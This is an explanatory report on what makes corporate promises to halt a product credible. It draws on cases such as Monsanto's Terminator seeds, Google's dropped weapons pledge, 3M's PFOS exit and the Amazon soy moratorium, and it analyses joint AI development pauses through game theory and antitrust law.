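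A company's promise to halt is more credible if it has a substitute product to sell, because it gives up less profit by halting, and less credible if the market for the technology is growing. Public reporting and whistleblower protection make a breach easier to notice. A penalty clause increases what the company would lose by breaking its promise, but that loss shrinks if every competitor is already doing what the company promised not to do and customers have nowhere else to go.

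The condition applies to a secret breach that ends when it is discovered. A company can also cancel its promise openly, take the loss once, and earn the profit for as long as the market lasts. If the profit is $30 million a quarter, a company that lost $100 million by cancelling would be ahead within a year. Inspectors can't deter this, because there is no secret breach to discover. To prevent open cancellation, the loss has to exceed all the profit the company expects from returning to the market, which is a much harder condition to meet.

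### Six sources of credibility

Money already spent on a halt makes the promise more credible only if it makes going back less attractive. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, give the example of a firm that builds pollution control into its production technology and would have to buy new equipment to return to the dirtier process. They also suggest that a firm can use advertising to tie its image irrevocably to a promise, so that it would lose more by breaking it.

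A promise to halt is more credible when outsiders can test whether it has been kept. If nobody can tell what would count as a breach, people will almost never notice one, however many are watching. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, so outsiders can check whether a company's emissions fell as promised, but few industries publish comparable data.

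Inspectors can find what public data miss, but they need somebody to act on what they find. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their own plants. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the institute has twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made independent certification compulsory in 2005, but *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

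A promise to halt is more credible when a contract or law backs it. A contract gives someone else the right to enforce the halt. For example, a logging company can sell an environmental group an easement, a legal right to control how the company cuts its trees. If the company changes its mind, it has to persuade the group or face it in court. Trade associations are in a weaker position, because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

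If a promise to halt names an end date or event, outsiders know when to check on it, as they did with Amazon's one-year limit in 2021. The end condition also limits the company's sacrifice. A company that forgoes $30 million a quarter knows that a one-year halt will cost it $120 million, whereas an open-ended halt could cost any amount. The one-year promise is easier to believe for that year, but it gives no assurance afterwards.

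A promise to halt is more credible when the company gives up little by keeping it. If a halt costs $100,000 a quarter, a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 million by breaking the promise is enough to sustain it, since the expected loss is $200,000. Almost any company would keep such a promise, so keeping it reveals very little about what the company would do with $30 million a quarter at stake. The company might have stayed out of the market without promising anything.

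### Monsanto's sterile seeds

In 1999 the American seed and chemical company Monsanto promised not to sell seeds engineered to produce crops with sterile seeds. Farmers who planted them would have had to buy seed every year instead of saving part of the harvest for planting. The US Department of Agriculture and a seed company, Delta & Pine Land, had jointly patented one such technology, which became known as Terminator.

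Monsanto announced plans in spring 1998 to merge with Delta & Pine Land. The bid made Terminator a public relations disaster for Monsanto, according to Pesticide Action Network's *Monsanto Won't Commercialize Terminator*. Farmers, environmental groups and development agencies protested for nearly two years (Halweil, *Monsanto drops the terminator*). An estimated 80 per cent of farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America relied on saved seed.

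Monsanto conceded in two steps. In April 1999 it called for an independent review of all "gene protection systems", the industry's term for technologies that stop farmers from reusing engineered seeds or traits without paying. It pledged not to commercialise any of them until the review was complete and Monsanto had responded to the issues raised. Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, then met Monsanto's board and raised his objections. (Vidal (1999), in the Guardian, dates the meeting to 14 July, but Monsanto's letter dates it to June.) On 4 October the chief executive, Robert Shapiro, wrote to Conway with "a public commitment not to commercialize sterile seed technologies".

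Conway's arguments probably mattered, but Monsanto also had commercial reasons to listen. Down To Earth's *Going slow on terminators* (1999) reports that Europeans were resisting genetically modified food and that some experts thought Monsanto feared American farmers would abandon modified seed. Shapiro mentioned the company's "very important grower constituency". Losing existing customers could have cost Monsanto far more than Terminator could have earned it in the near future.

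Monsanto gave up very little in 1999. *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (Shapiro, 1999) acknowledges that the company did not yet own any sterile-seed technology. The version it hoped to acquire was at least five years from the market and might never work. Monsanto also held patents on methods that would leave the seed fertile but could switch off the engineered trait, and Shapiro did not rule out developing them. The April pledge still applied to these methods, but Monsanto could sell them once the review was over and it had replied to its critics.

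Campaigners noticed the gap in Monsanto's promise to halt its terminator gene technology. ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) welcomed the promise but complained in the same headline that Monsanto was still working on other "Traitor Technologies". Cory Ollikka, the president of Canada's National Farmers Union, called the promise "welcome news in a very small sort of way", according to The Western Producer's *Halt on terminator gene gets critics reevaluating*.

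Monsanto's promise not to sell sterile seed was easy to believe. Any farmer who replanted some of the harvest would have discovered a violation within a season. Breaking the promise would probably have led to a large loss, while keeping it meant giving up almost no profit, so the halt needed no inspector. The promise would have been seriously tested only if the technology had started to work.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Shapiro set no end date and did not say what would happen if Monsanto changed hands, which it soon did. In 2003 the International Seed Federation, an industry body, published a paper in favour of the technology with a Monsanto employee among its authors, according to GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology*. A campaigner from ETC Group accused the company of forgetting its pledge "not to develop" seed sterilisation, but Shapiro had promised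 only not to commercialise it. The paper did not break that promise, though it suggests that Monsanto's political attitude had changed.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons also followed a public protest, this time by its own staff. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included the promise.

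The principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", with four entries:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies meant for ends that conflict with generally recognised human rights or international law.

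Google called its principles "concrete standards", but it also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". It said it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

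The wording of Google's pledge left room for military work. A general-purpose AI model does not have injury as its principal purpose, even if an army uses it to choose targets. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in force, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to The Next Web. Outsiders could not easily have shown that such a contract broke the pledge.

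On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of forbidden AI applications, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day. The list had stood for almost six years and eight months. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new policy, gave three main reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, there was global competition to lead in it, and democracies ought to lead. The post did not mention that Google had removed the list.

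Google kept parts of two entries in weaker form. It still promised to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with international law and human rights, but it removed the specific exclusions for weapons and surveillance. A year later, Google (2026) said the revision reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

| Source of credibility | Monsanto, 1999 | Google, 2018 |
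|---|---|---|
| Cost already paid | None | It gave up renewal of the Maven contract |
| Test for outsiders | Whether sterile seed was on sale | Whether injury was a technology's "principal purpose" |
| Inspector | None | None |
| Contract or law | None | None |
| End condition | None | None |
| Value given up | Close to zero at the time | One contract at first, then a growing market |

Google had made the larger sacrifice at the start, but this did not keep the pledge in place. The lost Maven contract was a fairly costly signal of what Google's managers wanted in 2018, or at least of how much they feared their staff, but it did not make military work less attractive in 2025. Google could cancel its promise openly instead of breaching it in secret, and by then it had less to lose by cancelling.

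Nolan (2026) describes part of the reason in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Layoffs had weakened technology workers' bargaining power. A former employee who resigned over Maven told her that Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. These changes reduced the loss Google would suffer from disappointing its employees.

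In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May, but Google went ahead. It could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Refusing had also become riskier, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for turning them down. In October an engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, resigned over its military work (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*), but one resignation threatens a company far less than a staff revolt.

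A written clause adds little credibility to a promise if nobody can enforce it. A Google spokesperson told Axios that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Google's contract with the Pentagon contains similar language, but experts told Nolan that this language places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*).

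In February 2026, after it had dropped the pledge, Google still withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, following an internal ethics review. But the company decides such cases one at a time and has no published rule that outsiders could use to predict its next decision.

### Restraint as a way to avoid a law

Monsanto and Google restrained themselves under pressure from customers and staff. Companies may also do so to prevent a law, or to get a milder one. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model of this, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Finally, the firms compete in the market.

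Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would give consumers cleaner air worth $50 million and that winning it would cost them $30 million. They would campaign, because they would gain $20 million. Now suppose the firms first cut enough pollution to give consumers a benefit of $25 million, and that a law on top of this would raise the total to $53 million. Campaigning would leave consumers with $23 million after costs, less than they already have, so they would not campaign. The firms would avoid a stricter standard, and consumers would be $5 million better off than if the firms had done nothing and consumers had fought for the law.

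Maxwell and his co-authors show that, under certain conditions, both sides always gain in this way when voluntary cuts prevent a campaign, though the cuts may still fall well short of what would be best for society. The strategy works only if campaigning is neither too hard nor too easy. Firms would have no reason to act if consumers could never organise, and they could not afford to satisfy consumers if organising were very easy.

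American data give the model some support. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although the government did not regulate them. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and the study used this membership as a measure of the threat of regulation.

Experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) suggest that modest voluntary programmes make voters, activists and government officials less likely to ask for strict laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

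The model assumes that firms cannot undo their voluntary cuts, and the credibility of a halt depends on that assumption. If firms can undo them, the bargain is unstable, because a halt that persuades legislators to drop a bill also removes the threat that made the halt worth keeping. Campaigners could organise again, but this would take more effort and expense, and the company might reasonably bet that they won't. A company can solve this problem by making the halt hard to reverse, for example by granting an easement or rebuilding a factory, but not by issuing a statement of principles.

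### An industry code without penalties

Industry-wide self-regulation is also difficult because companies can benefit from a code's good reputation without doing the work it requires. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each firm is therefore tempted to leave the effort to others.

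The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme came to the United States in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent over the decade. The main trade association required all its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it did not tell them how far to cut pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

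King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the government's toxic-release reports for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect from its size and line of business, since a large pesticide plant may release more than a small paint factory even if its managers are more careful.

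Members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more than was typical for their line of business. They did not improve faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant in models that controlled for each firm's or facility's fixed characteristics. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

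King and Lenox's study suggests that the code gave poor performers the same credential as everyone else without making them improve. The study is often cited as evidence that weak codes attract poor performers who want to hide among good ones, but its support for that claim is weaker. Many of the dirtier firms were already in the trade association when it made the programme compulsory, and the study found no sign of dirty firms rushing to join later or clean ones leaving.

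Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher verdict in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* Using data up to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The industry had by then begun to reform the programme, replacing its codes and adding third-party verification for security, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later reported better results in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

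### Why a selfish motive can help

Responsible Care did much better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 per cent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

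Self-interest plausibly explains the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. Members therefore had a reason to follow the safety advice even when nobody was checking. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different statistical methods, but it fits the condition well. When stopping a dangerous practice saves the company money, the profit forgone is negative, so the halt should hold even if there is no chance of detection.

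A selfish motive is not a good reason to dismiss a promise to halt. Outsiders can often observe a company's costs and markets and predict from them when it will be tempted to break its promise. They find it much harder to judge its leaders' moral commitment, which may also end when the chief executive leaves. DuPont's 1975 promise on chlorofluorocarbons, for example, became much easier to believe once the company expected to profit from substitutes.

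A promise made out of self-interest lasts only as long as that interest. Google had good reason to placate its engineers in 2018, when they could force it to give up a contract, and much less reason in 2025. The bargaining power of Google's staff was therefore a better guide to whether the pledge would last than the wording of the company's principles.

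## What rivals do when one company halts

If Google had refused its classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, the Pentagon could still have used AI from Google's competitors. The effect of a halt depends heavily on how other suppliers respond, and they have four main options.

Rivals can copy the halt, as two American producers did within five months of DuPont's 1988 announcement on chlorofluorocarbons. They can also ignore it and sell as much as they would have anyway, sell more by taking over the abandoned customers, or press for rules that bind everyone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took this last approach in 2026 when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

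Only sales figures can show whether a rival profited from a halt or simply ignored it, and those figures are missing for specialist facial recognition vendors.

### Why each company keeps going

Game theorists call the underlying problem the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B are developing the same risky technology, and each must decide whether to halt. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for A (first number) and B (second number), counting both profit and the risk of an accident.

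| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A scores 5 by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both continue and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had halted.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI company to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because none of the companies could be confident that the others would follow.

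A joint halt becomes stable if a company scores less than 3 by continuing while the other halts. A 3-point penalty for breaking an agreement would achieve this by reducing that score from 5 to 2. But if the penalty applies only when the other company has halted, each company still does better by continuing if its rival continues, so both could remain stuck at 1. Each would need some assurance that the other was going to halt. A law that fined any company for continuing, whatever its rival did, would remove this problem because halting would then always score higher.

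Repetition can also help. Suppose A and B make the choice every quarter, and each resumes work for good if it finds that the other has cheated. A company that cheats gains 2 points in the first quarter and loses 2 in every later one, because it scores 1 when it could have scored 3. It does at least as well by keeping the agreement if, each quarter, there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the contest will continue for another quarter. If cheating takes two quarters to discover, the chance has to be at least 71 per cent. Faster detection therefore makes a joint halt easier to sustain. Repetition helps less in a race that one company can win outright, because the threat to resume work has little effect on a company that has already won.

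Greater fear of an accident does not necessarily lead both companies to halt. Suppose both consider racing each other so dangerous that they score it −4. Halting alone scores 0, which is now better than racing, but continuing alone still scores 5, so each company wants the other to stop. The joint halt becomes stable only if the companies also think that building the technology alone is dangerous. Felstead notes that each AI company may believe it is more careful than its competitors. A company that believes this will see its rivals' work as the main danger and its own as part of the solution.

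### Measuring the effect on sales and on a race

For a product already on sale, the effect of a halt is

*net reduction* = *S* × (1 − *r*)

where *S* is the amount the company stops selling and *r* is replacement by rivals, written as a fraction. If a company stops selling 1,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and its rivals sell 700 tonnes more than they otherwise would have, *r* is 0.7 and total sales fall by 300 tonnes. If rivals partly copy the halt and sell 200 tonnes less, *r* is −0.2 and sales fall by 1,200 tonnes.

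The formula assumes that every tonne does the same harm, whoever makes it. If the rivals' factories leaked twice as much per tonne, their extra 700 tonnes would do as much harm as 1,400 tonnes from the company that halted, and the halt would have increased the total harm.

In a development race there may be no sales to count. What matters is how much later somebody reaches the next level of capability. If the leading company pauses, then

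*delay to the frontier* ≤ the smaller of *P* and *L*

where *P* is the length of the pause and *L* is the company's lead over the next one. A company with a three-week lead that pauses for six weeks delays the frontier by at most three weeks, because after that its rival gets there first. It also finishes three weeks behind. With a ten-week lead, the same pause could delay the frontier by the full six weeks and leave the company in front. A pause by a company that is not in the lead doesn't delay the frontier at all.

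This limit holds only if rivals don't change their pace in response. They might speed up if the pause frees chips or staff they can use, which would shorten the delay. They might slow down because they feel less pressure, had been learning from the leader's releases, or decide to copy the pause, and then the delay could exceed the original lead. The delay can also fall short of the limit if the paused company continues other work and catches up quickly afterwards.

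A joint pause can delay the frontier by no more than the participants' lead over the most advanced company that has not joined. If three companies stop for six months and a fourth is two months behind them, the pause delays the frontier by up to two months. Adding the fourth company would help more than extending the pause to a year.

Paul Berg's unilateral halt in 1971 probably delayed his field little, since Cohen and Boyer cloned genes by another method within two years.

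### 3M gives up PFOS

3M's exit from perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS) tests the sales formula better than the facial-recognition halts do, because production figures are available. 3M, an American manufacturer, used PFOS and related chemicals in Scotchgard stain repellents, food packaging and fire-fighting foam. On 16 May 2000 it announced that it would stop making these chemicals.

The products brought in about 2 per cent of annual sales of nearly $16 billion, according to the press release from 3M (2000), or roughly $320 million. That was about the same share of revenue as chlorofluorocarbons had provided for DuPont. 3M expected a one-time charge of around $200 million, and about 1,500 of its 71,000 employees had jobs connected with the products. Investors were not alarmed. The shares rose by $4.125 that day to $90.06, according to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight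 on fluorocarbons*. (The press release also forecast higher profits for 2001 than analysts expected, so the rise may have had little to do with PFOS.)

3M had found traces of PFOS in the blood of the general population and reported them to the EPA. Further studies found the chemical in fish, birds and marine mammals around the world. On the day of the announcement, an EPA official told foreign governments that PFOS appeared to combine persistence, accumulation in the body and toxicity "to an extraordinary degree" (Auer 2000, *Phaseout of PFOS*). In one experiment on rats, all the first-generation offspring died at the higher doses. 3M maintained that the low levels found in people were harmless.

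Accounts differ on how much the EPA influenced the decision. Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, argues that the agency had no realistic way to ban the chemical. It had spent nearly ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record to ban asbestos under the same law, and a court still struck down most of the ban. The evidence on PFOS was much thinner. Higgins concludes that 3M acted mainly out of a commitment to environmental responsibility and to protect its reputation, and that fear of lawsuits played at most a minor part.

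The EPA probably mattered more than this. Auer agreed that regulation would have been "difficult and time consuming at best", but he also wrote that 3M's decision followed negotiations with the agency, which regarded continued production as unacceptable. The exit still counts as voluntary, but a company whose regulator takes that position can expect years of bad publicity even without a ban. Higgins's view of the lawsuits also looks worse now, since 3M agreed in 2023 to pay American water suppliers more than $10 billion over contamination with this family of chemicals.

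3M had said it would substantially stop production by the end of 2000. In July it sent the EPA a more detailed schedule, the *Phase-out Plan for POSF-Based Products* (2000). Customers had until 1 October to place final orders, which could not exceed half of what they had bought in 1999. Production would fall to 12.3 per cent of the 2000 level in 2001 and 4.5 per cent in 2002, and then cease. The remaining output was for uses that protected health or safety, had no ready substitute, or met a government specification. The plan applied worldwide, unlike DuPont's 1992 promise on chlorofluorocarbons.

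### Chinese companies enter the market

The EPA hoped that rivals would copy 3M. Auer thought there might be producers in Italy, Germany, Japan and Russia, and the agency planned to ask foreign governments and manufacturers to support a voluntary phase-out. It did not foresee that the most important new suppliers would be Chinese. Some Chinese companies began mass production in 2003, after 3M and others had stopped, and were soon exporting half their output (Qian 2009, *PFOS-related Actions Taken by China*).

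Production figures for perfluorooctanesulfonyl fluoride (POSF), the starting material for the whole product line, give a rough replacement share. 3M expected to make 8.1 million pounds, or about 3,670 tonnes, in 2000. Yao reports in *Obstacles In Risk Management On PFOS In China* that 15 Chinese companies made more than 200 tonnes in 2006 and exported 100 tonnes to Brazil, the European Union and Japan. If all 200 tonnes replaced 3M's output, the replacement share *r* was about 5 per cent, and the net reduction was nearly 3,500 tonnes a year.

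This calculation probably underestimates replacement. It leaves out Europe and Japan, and Yao's survey, which covered civilian producers, missed an unknown number of small and medium-sized ones. But some of the Chinese output might have appeared even if 3M had kept producing. If true replacement was three times as large, *r* would still be only about 16 per cent.

Later figures also suggest that Chinese production stayed much smaller than 3M's had been. In *Highly Resolved Life Cycle Emissions of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*, Song, Mei and colleagues (2026) estimate that China made 3,601 tonnes of PFOS between 1985 and 2023, with a peak around 2010. That total is slightly less than the amount of POSF 3M expected to make in 2000 alone, although PFOS and POSF are different chemicals, so their weights are only roughly comparable.

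Rivals replaced little of what 3M had stopped making, largely because customers moved to different chemicals. Higgins reports that 3M and several other manufacturers introduced alternatives within months of the announcement. The EPA also made it harder to return to PFOS in the United States by issuing rules in March and December 2002 that limited new uses of the chemicals 3M had given up. Those rules applied to any company that wanted to take 3M's place in the American market, but not to Chinese companies selling at home.

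The exit did less for the environment than the fall in PFOS suggests, because many of the replacements were also PFAS, a broad family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. It also moved some of the pollution to China. Song and colleagues estimate that PFOS emissions there rose more than 18-fold between 2000 and 2009, to about 156 tonnes a year, with a plausible range of 21 to 569 tonnes.

A treaty and national law eventually restricted the new producers. Governments listed PFOS under the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants in 2009. China began restricting it in 2014 and banned it completely on 1 January 2024, according to *Spatiotemporal Trend of PFAS in Estuarine Sediments*. Researchers disagree about how quickly emissions fell between those two dates. *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China's air, water and soil* estimates 5.2 tonnes in 2021, while Song and colleagues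 estimate about 70 tonnes in 2023.

### DuPont starts making PFOA

3M's exit went worse for a related chemical, perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA). DuPont had bought PFOA from 3M for decades as a processing aid for fluoropolymers, the group of plastics that includes Teflon. In 2002 DuPont began making its own. It says it did so to "maintain continuity for customers with critical applications", that no replacements existed at the time, and that it believed PFOA could be made safely.

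Tests indicated that PFOA had seeped into the groundwater beneath the new plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, within three months of the start of production, according to the PFAS Project. DuPont did not stop using the chemical until 2015, under a voluntary programme that the EPA had set up with eight manufacturers in 2006. *Life cycle analysis of PFOA* describes a shift in industrial sources of PFOA since 2002 from North America, Europe and Japan towards emerging Asian economies.

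DuPont's account gives no volumes, so *r* can't be calculated for PFOA as a whole. But DuPont probably replaced nearly all of the PFOA it had been buying from 3M. Carpet makers could treat their carpets with something else, and few of them could have built a chemical plant, whereas DuPont needed PFOA for a valuable business and knew how to make it. When a supplier's largest customers can make the product themselves, its refusal to sell may do little more than shift production to them.

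### The Amazon soy moratorium

The Amazon soy moratorium was a collective halt on buying a crop, not on developing a technology. It is useful here because satellites recorded changes in the forest, so researchers could estimate its effect far better than anyone can estimate the effect of halts on facial recognition.

Under pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, the largest soy traders in Brazil agreed in 2006 to a moratorium on buying soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. They first set the cut-off date at July 2006, then moved it to 22 July 2008 to match a change in Brazilian forest law. Sa Pessoa's *Contradictions found in Brazil's goal to slow soy production, Amazon deforestation* explains that the pact was stricter than that law. The law requires farmers in the Amazon to preserve 80 per cent of their land and lets them clear the rest, but the traders would not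 buy soy grown on any land cleared after the cut-off.

The member traders bought roughly 90 per cent of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon, so a farmer they turned away had few other buyers. Brazil's space agency was already mapping forest clearance from satellite images. The traders compared these maps with images of soy fields and blocked farms that had planted on recently cleared land. Each trader could therefore expect the others to notice quickly if it cheated, which cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires.

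According to Sa Pessoa, a study published in Science in July 2026 found that the moratorium reduced deforestation in at-risk areas by 35 per cent in its first decade, without hurting productivity. That figure estimates the effect of the pact alone. Deforestation across the whole Amazon fell by much more for several years after 2004, but the government was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly, so the traders' pact doesn't account for all of that decline.

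Some of the clearing moved elsewhere. A rancher could sell old pasture to a soy farmer and clear forest for cattle, which the pact did not cover. Soy could also expand in the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east. In a 2022 modelling study in Nature Communications, Nelson Villoria and colleagues estimated that for soy policies of this type, extra clearing in other parts of Brazil offset 43 to 50 per cent of the deforestation avoided. By that estimate, every 100 hectares of forest saved by the traders meant 50 to 57 hectares saved in the country as a whole. That is still a large benefit, but the pact had unusually high coverage and good monitoring.

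### How the soy pact ended

Soy growers had long complained that the moratorium stopped them from using land they could legally clear. Their allies attacked it through competition law and taxes.

The agriculture committee of Brazil's lower house, whose chairman was a soy producer, complained to the national competition authority, CADE, according to Brasil de Fato (2026). In August 2025 CADE's investigators accused 30 exporters of forming a cartel, All About Feed reported. The investigators gave the exporters ten days to suspend the pact or face fines, and objected that its members were sharing commercially sensitive information (The Dairy Site's *Brazil judge blocks suspension of Amazon soy pact*). A federal judge blocked the order a week later, calling it "disproportionate and premature", according to AFP's *Brazil court restores Amazon-protecting soy moratorium* (2025).

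The competition case had stalled, but the tax measures succeeded. From 1 January 2026, the state of Mato Grosso withdrew tax benefits from companies that took part in the moratorium. According to Feed & Grain, the traders' association Abiove, whose members include ADM, Bunge and Cargill, then announced that it was leaving. It said the companies would keep their own conservation commitments. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão had passed similar laws by the summer, according to Valor International.

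In August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court declared the moratorium constitutional and ordered an end to the court cases and competition proceedings against it. In the same session it upheld the state laws that punished companies for joining. The traders had already left by then, according to The Brazilian Report's *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*. CADE had closed its investigation by 21 August, according to MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026), but the pact did not revive. At the end of November, Garattoni's *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (2026) still described it as abandoned.

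The Amazon Soy Moratorium lasted about nineteen and a half years, far longer than most of the halts in this report. The traders left within days of membership becoming expensive. A study in *Science* forecasts up to 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over the next decade. BusinessGreen's *WWF warns end of Amazon Soy Moratorium could fuel 1.4 million hectares* (2026) notes that the forecast assumes nothing replaces the pact.

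### Why an agreement to stop can be illegal

Competition law exists to make companies decide separately what to buy, make and sell. If all the big traders agree to refuse a farmer's crop, the farmer cannot use one trader's offer to bargain with another. If all the manufacturers of a product agree to make less of it, buyers pay more. An agreement with a good purpose can have the same effects, and a cartel could easily claim a good purpose. This is why CADE could treat a conservation pact as a suspected cartel, and why the moratorium's high coverage and shared information, which made it effective, also raised suspicion.

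American law raises the same difficulty for AI companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause might fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

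The companies might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason and still lose. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger public safety, but the court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, whose risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the company. That is possible, but bad engineering can also kill people who never hired an engineer, as when a bridge collapses.

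### What AI companies could agree to

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, contains the most detailed plan for a joint AI pause. It proposes that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed a test, its developer would stop training and deploying it and tell the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. They would all restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Work would resume once somebody had analysed the danger and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

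Alaga and Schuett left the hardest definitions open, including how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as "similar". They described four versions of the scheme and recognised competition law as an obstacle. Felstead has since compared the legal risks of the voluntary, contractual and audited versions, and considered what a statute would change.

| Version | How a pause comes about | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
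|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | The companies promise one another to pause | High, possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each company contracts with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still uncertain |
| Legal requirement | A law obliges companies to test and pause | Largely gone |

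The legally safest form of voluntary pause is also the weakest, because each company can keep racing. Notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more credible but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A shared auditor would only partly avoid this legal risk, because one company's failed test would still restrict its competitors' output.

A friendly administration could not remove the antitrust risk by promising not to sue, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring their own cases, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests the agencies use it to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. That explanation would reassure companies somewhat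 but would not bind the courts.

Competitors do have one fairly safe way to act together, which is to lobby for a law. American courts have long allowed this, even when the law would restrict competition. AI companies that cannot lawfully agree to pause can therefore jointly ask Congress to require them all to pause. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

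An American law would not necessarily stop companies elsewhere. If it halted every American developer for six months and the leading foreign developer were four months behind, the next advance would come at most four months late, unless the foreign developer stopped too.

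## Pauses by AI companies from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or stopped parts of their training at least five times between April and November 2026. No law required them to, and they had no public agreement with each other. Both companies had delayed models before, but on a smaller scale.

### Two early delays

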